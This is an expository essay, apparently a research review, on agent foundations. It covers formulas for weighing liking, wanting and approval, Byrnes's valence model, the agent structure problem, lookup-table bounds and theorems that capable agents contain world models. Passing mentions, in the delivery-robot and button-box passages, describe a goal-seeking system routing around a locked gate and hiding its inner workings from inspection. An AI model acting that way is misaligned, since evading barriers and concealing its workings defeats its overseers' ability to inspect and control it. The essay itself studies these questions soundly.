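where L, W and A are the scores for liking, wanting and approving. Squaring makes one very low score cost more than several middling ones. Suppose checking the phone scores 20, 90 and 30, and leaving it alone scores 40, 20 and 80. Checking then gets −11,400 and leaving it gets −10,400, so the AI should help the person leave it alone. But if the AI had measured the wanting score for leaving it as 10 instead of 20, that option would get −12,100 and checking would win. A small error in a quantity that nobody knows how to measure precisely would reverse the decision.

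The choice of formula also matters. In the team's example of a dieter with a sweet tooth, this formula favours eating the sugar. Another formula, which gives more weight to the lowest score and to approval, favours never seeing any sugar. A reader objected that any adequate formula might have to be very complicated and depend on things that cut across the three categories.

The team's better idea was to treat disagreement among the scores as a warning that one of them may be wrong. An AI could then ask the person about the phone instead of calculating an answer. This approach works even with crude measurements. A system that tracks only choices would not get this warning.

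Bagiński's review exposes a weakness in the 2018 scheme. The team defined wanting as incentive salience and planned to infer it from behaviour, but behaviour also comes from conscious plans. Someone who picks up a phone because it buzzed looks the same as someone who picks it up to call a doctor. The review suggests a way for an AI to tell them apart without a brain scanner, since incentive salience depends heavily on cues. If the person checks the phone far less with notifications off, and doesn't miss checking, cues were probably causing most of it.

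### Byrnes's alternative, and the reception of the review

Byrnes started writing about the brain and AI before Bagiński's review, which links to his post on the salt experiment. His later series on valence covers similar ground in different terms. By valence he means a signal that continues or stops a thought, along with any action that is part of it, so it is closer to wanting than to liking. He ties pleasure to a separate signal from innate circuits. In his simplest model, valence is a weighted average of that signal and a learned guess. If you are cold in bed, getting up to fetch a sweater might score −2 for pleasure and +4 on the learned guess. With equal weights the valence is +1, so you get up without enjoying it. The pleasure signal also corrects the guess over time, much as in Berridge's account. Byrnes gave this account of pleasure about a 30% chance of being wrong in an important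 way.

Byrnes also rejects the common view that urges come from the brain's reward system while deeply held goals come from somewhere else. He thinks friendship and curiosity depend on innate drives as much as hunger does. If so, an AI could not identify a person's real values by discarding everything the reward system produced. It would need some other reason to favor a resolution the person made in the evening over the urge to check a buzzing phone.

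His programme is more ambitious than the review. In *Social drives 1* he describes an effort to understand how the brain's innate social drives work, partly in the hope of finding tools for alignment. The 2023 team similarly hoped to learn how brains produce concern for others, but Bagiński's review does not address that question.

The review attracted little attention. It has a score of 23 and three comments on LessWrong's topic page *Wanting vs Liking*, compared with a score of 34 and four comments for the 2018 post. Byrnes added the review to the page's short reading list in October 2023, six weeks after it came out.

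One reader argued that nobody can want and like the same thing at the same time. You want a Coca-Cola until you have it, and then you like it and no longer want it. The reader acknowledged that disliking is a harder case, since someone caught in the rain seems both to dislike being wet and to want not to be wet. The reader answered that this person wants to get dry, which is still in the future.

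The same answer weakens the original argument. Someone halfway through a Coca-Cola can like this sip and want the next one. Socrates similarly says in Plato's *Symposium* that when a healthy man says he wants health, he means he wants to keep it. The original argument also applies only to conscious wanting, because "wanting" can continue while an animal is eating.

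## The 2024 project: does agent-like behaviour imply agent-like structure?

Altair's team studied systems in general rather than brains. They asked whether a system that reliably brings about certain outcomes must contain a model of the world and a way of searching for plans.

Two delivery robots could both make every delivery in a month of tests, one by following a stored list of turns for each address and the other by searching a map for a route. If a road then closed, the first robot would stop at the barrier and the second would find another way. The second would also find another way if somebody locked a gate to keep it out. *Behavior versus structure*, a page by Altair's research group, Dovetail, argues that good behaviour on some inputs need not carry over to others, but that a system with an agent's structure will go on acting like an agent in new situations. Developers can test only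 a small fraction of the inputs an AI system will receive, so it would help them to know which kind of system they have.

Dovetail thinks a negative answer would also be useful. If some systems perform well across many environments without having an agent-like structure, developers could build those instead, and Dovetail expects them to be less dangerous. This advantage is limited, since a system that copied a dangerous agent's actions would do the same damage in every situation where it copied them.

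### From Garrabrant to Wentworth

Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* traces the question within agent foundations to a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, and said that neither term had a clear meaning. By architecture he meant something like a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

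Garrabrant allowed the architecture to be outside the system. A lookup table, which stores a ready-made action for every situation, does no searching, but perhaps only an agent could have filled it in. Similarly, a wasp that repeats one fixed routine may owe its success to evolution, which Garrabrant wanted his definition to include.

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), John Wentworth asked for a proof that a system which robustly steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of their possible states very likely has a world model and a search process inside it. The probability should approach 1 as the system gets larger or more powerful. This would be a selection theorem, a proof that systems selected for some behaviour tend to have a certain internal structure. Thomas Kwa had already offered $5,000 to anyone who stated the theorem precisely and proved it before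 Wentworth did.

Wentworth thinks of the search process as a module that takes in a problem, outputs a plan, and exchanges almost no other information with the rest of the system. The world model is another module, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries.

In the comments, Alex Flint described a program that might do without these modules. It starts with a rough plan and samples several possible models of the world. It adjusts the plan slightly for each model, giving more weight to those that fit the evidence better, then repeats with new samples. In the long run it should arrive at the same plan as an agent with separate modules, but inspecting its memory would not reveal a world model. So the theorem Wentworth wanted is probably false unless the system's resources are limited. Flint's program needs more computation than a modular agent, and Flint thought it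 would be very interesting to prove that the most efficient agents do keep modelling and planning separate.

### Altair's loose formalism

*Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem*, which Altair published in April 2024, sets out the objects that a theorem would have to connect, but leaves several of them undefined. It contains no theorem and, according to Altair, no conjecture.

There is an environment and a policy, Altair's word for anything that chooses actions, whether or not it is an agent. The environment has a state s and the policy has a memory m. At each step the policy receives an observation, updates its memory and acts, and the action changes the environment:

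m′ = Φ_π(m, obs(s))

s′ = Φ_env(s, act(m′))

Here Φ_π and Φ_env are the rules for how the memory and the environment change. For simplicity, Altair makes every observation and action a 0 or a 1. For a thermostat, s would include the room's temperature, the observation would be "too cold" or "warm enough", and the action would be turning the heater on or off.

A thermostat's behaviour in one room proves little about its structure, so Altair runs each policy in a class of environments, ENV. This class has to be varied, because in mazes without loops, for example, a policy that follows the left wall always gets out, and nobody would call it an agent. The class of policies, POL, should include lookup tables, perfect planners and whatever trained neural networks do internally. Each policy π has a description length, len(π), which is roughly the size of its program.

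The performance of a policy, perf(π, t), is a single number for how well it has done by time t across all the environments. Altair leaves the formula open but suggests expected utility, which would score the environment's states by how desirable they are and average over environments, with more weight on the simpler ones. The next step is to discard every policy that performs worse than r or is longer than n:

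POL(t, r, n) = {π : perf(π, t) ≥ r and len(π) ≤ n}

Altair wants to know the internal structure of the remaining policies. A function struct(π) would measure how agent-like that structure is, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent. The working hypothesis is that an agent has a world model that it updates on observations, a planning module that uses the model to predict the outcomes of candidate actions, and a representation of its values that it uses to choose among those outcomes.

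Finally, let δ be the gap between a policy's performance and ideal performance, and use it in place of r. The theorem Altair hopes for would supply a function ε such that every remaining policy satisfies

struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

Someone who knew how large an AI model was, how long it had run and how well it had done could then work out the least agent structure it must have. If ε came to 0.2, the model would score at least 0.8. Setting ε to 1 makes the statement true but useless, so ε should shrink towards 0 as t grows and δ falls. (The post has δ going to infinity, which must be a slip, since a larger gap means a worse policy.)

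Most of the difficulty is now in defining struct, which nobody has done. If it measured only good performance, the theorem would be trivially true. If it required separate modules, Flint's program might be a counterexample, unless the length limit or some limit on computation ruled it out.

### The lookup table

The length limit is there because of lookup tables. For any policy that performs well, there could be a table that produces exactly the same actions with no world model and no search. But tables get long. With 10 possible observations per step and 20 steps, a table needs a row for every sequence of up to 20 observations:

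10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰

Even at one bit per row, the table would fill about 14 million one-terabyte drives. A program that computes its actions stays the same length however long it runs, so a suitable limit on length could allow the program and exclude the table.

This works only if the environments are varied enough to produce most of those sequences. If there were only 1,000 environments, and both they and the policy were deterministic, at most 1,000 different sequences could occur in 20 steps. A table would then need no more than 20,000 rows and could easily fit within the length limit.

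Alfred Harwood, a member of the 2024 team, later calculated how short a lookup table can be. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* (2025), which Harwood wrote during an Altair fellowship, considers a table that gives the right outputs for N inputs. Such a table has 2N entries, counting inputs and outputs. If the entries are all different, even the most efficient code for them takes 2N log₂(2N) bits. So a million-bit program that has correctly answered 31,400 different inputs, with a different output each time, can't be just a table.

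Harwood calls this a very weak selection theorem, which is fair, since it excludes only pure tables. A reader commented that almost all real programs mix tables with computation, and that the algorithm a program runs matters much more for predicting it.

### What the team produced

Altair writes that the project was too short for the team to find and prove a version of the theorem. The team looked for related literature and considered what different classes of environment would imply. They also worked on what "structure" and "modular" could mean mathematically, what makes one thing a model of another, how planning relates to search, and what a heuristic is.

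Tyler Tracy, another member, wrote a post on inferring a program's structure from its behaviour. Two programs can sort every list identically using different methods, so behaviour alone doesn't determine structure, but Tracy hoped that information about a program's size and running time would narrow the possibilities. Tracy also proposed tests to distinguish kinds of agents. For example, a program that can add any two ten-digit numbers can't be a lookup table of practical size, because the table would need about 10²⁰ rows. A program that can repeat the previous number it saw must have a memory.

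In another of Tracy's tests, one button raises a counter, another doesn't, and their roles vary from trial to trial. To bring the counter to the same value every time, a program must determine which button is which and store the result. Tracy concludes that such a program must be "model-based", but the little it needs to store is far from a world model in Wentworth's sense.

A reader objected that a box with a button that turns on a current may contain a simple switch or a radio link to a computer elsewhere, and nobody can tell which from outside. Tracy replied that other evidence could help, such as the delay after someone presses the button. This is reasonable for a slow radio link, but a system that deliberately hid its workings could presumably imitate the delay too.

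In the team's final presentation, Altair explained why structure matters as well as capability. Data centres use a lot of computing power to serve images, but people don't regard them as dangerous in the way they regard a system that pursues a goal. Altair said the team was also learning to use algorithmic information theory, which measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces it. They hoped to measure how many bits apart two algorithms are, and so how close a given program is to an ideal agent. That would have supplied the missing definition of struct, but Altair had no worked-out measure to present.

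Neither Altair nor Tracy says what Bagiński contributed.

### Theorems about world models

Altair's post also lists other theorems that someone might prove, including that policies which perform well contain a model of their environment. Much of the later progress has been on this part of the problem.

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that an agent that keeps performing well when its environment changes in many different ways must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. A causal model predicts the effects of interventions, as well as what usually occurs together. The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the rest of the environment, just as taking an umbrella does not affect the weather. This excludes much of what interested Wentworth, whose agents act to change the world around them.

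*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does cover agents that change their environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, each reachable from every other, and that the probabilities of moving between them never change. The agent sees the full state and doesn't act at random. For any goal that is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

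Under these assumptions, anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its choices can estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, an agent that can handle goals of 101 steps reveals P to within 0.075. With 10,001 steps, the error is at most 0.0075.

The method is to make the agent bet on how often its actions work. Suppose a robot's "forward" command works 70% of the time on a slippery floor. Someone asks the robot either to press the left button and then succeed at most k times in 100 tries, or to press the right button and then succeed more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the command works, so it should pick the more likely option. A perfect robot presses the right button for every k up to 69 and the left button from 70 onwards, so the switching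 point reveals the 70%.

The theorem requires that the agent can pursue longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can recover these probabilities from an agent that is perfect at goals for the next step but has no ability beyond that.

While working at Dovetail, Cifuentes (2026) extended the result to agents that choose their actions partly at random, in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*. For these agents, δ must be below a half, because at a half the agent could toss a coin between the two buttons and reveal nothing.

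For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes showed that goals with only two alternatives are enough, whereas the earlier proof needed goals with an enormous number of them. An experimenter can ask the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. If a perfect agent would rather bet on seven failures in a row than on one success, but prefers one success to eight failures in a row, the chance of success must be between about 0.188 and 0.203.

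Cifuentes also covered agents that cannot see the full state of the environment. The theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the true states and have no deadline. The agent can therefore achieve them by wandering at random, and it needs knowledge only to choose its bet at the start. Cifuentes points out that the result might fail if the agent also had to be quick. If the goals were about what the agent can observe, it might not need to know the true probabilities.

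A December 2025 LessWrong post by other researchers discusses an older result, the Touchette–Lloyd theorem, which relates control to information. Suppose a dial is equally likely to be in any of four positions, and a controller can turn it by zero, one, two or three places. Turning it blindly leaves the position just as uncertain. To bring the dial to the top every time, the controller must know where it started, which takes two bits of information. In general, each bit of information about the starting state lets a controller reduce uncertainty about the final state by at most one bit more than it could blindly. The theorem applies to very simple systems, but having two bits of information falls far short of having a world model.

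None of these theorems establishes how the agent works inside. Richens and colleagues, and Cifuentes after them, show that someone could reconstruct a model of the environment from an agent's choices. A gigantic lookup table that performed well enough would therefore also count as containing a world model. Wentworth had said in advance that results about behaviour alone would get no credit, and that a solution must allow for environments with hidden state. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous and that even a policy can be viewed as implicitly containing one.

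So the theorems show only that, under their assumptions, a capable agent contains the information a world model would hold. It is still unknown whether the agent must keep that model in a separate part that a planner uses. The theorems also don't show that the agent has a planning module or a representation of values, the other two parts of Altair's working definition.

### Can anyone test this kind of work?

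In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Altair tried to explain why the field does so few experiments. Altair's own work is reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems. Altair believes researchers already have the information they need about agents but don't understand it, much as people could work out the theory of computation without first building a modern computer.

An anonymous critic replied to the post that most elegant mathematics never applies to anything, and that only testing it against evidence shows which parts do. The critic saw little reason to trust a theory of agents about more powerful systems if it explains nothing about humans or current AI models, both of which are available to study. Another reader, Nate Showell, said that the field had persistently failed to connect its idealised models to real systems, and compared it to string theory.

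Altair answered that "experiments" had meant things like running machine learning code, and that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. After more than three years, he had nothing to check because he did not yet have a theory that made strong claims. He would not be surprised if developing one took a few more years. The aim was still a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems.

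That is a fair defence of early work, but it gives outsiders no way to distinguish slow progress from none. It also fits poorly with Altair's statement in the original post that existing AI models do not display the phenomenon he is trying to understand. Richens and colleagues offer a better answer to the critics. They tried their method on an agent as it learned, and the world model they recovered became more accurate as the agent became able to handle longer goals. The method worked even when the agent was much less competent than the theorem assumes. This shows that at least the part of the theory about world models can be tested.

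Bagiński also commented on the post. At first he doubted that mathematics and philosophy could be enough, and thought researchers should test a theorem on humans if it proved something surprising about a class of agents that includes them. The comparison with computing persuaded him that such tests might not be needed. But he thought agents could also turn out to be more like complex systems, which researchers often have to simulate and measure. His example was Kleiber's law, by which an animal's metabolic rate rises roughly as the three-quarters power of its mass. Biologists had found the pattern in measurements decades before Geoffrey West and colleagues derived it from the networks that carry resources around the body. Bagiński thinks it is still an open question whether the theory of agents will be more like the theory of computing or the study of complex systems.
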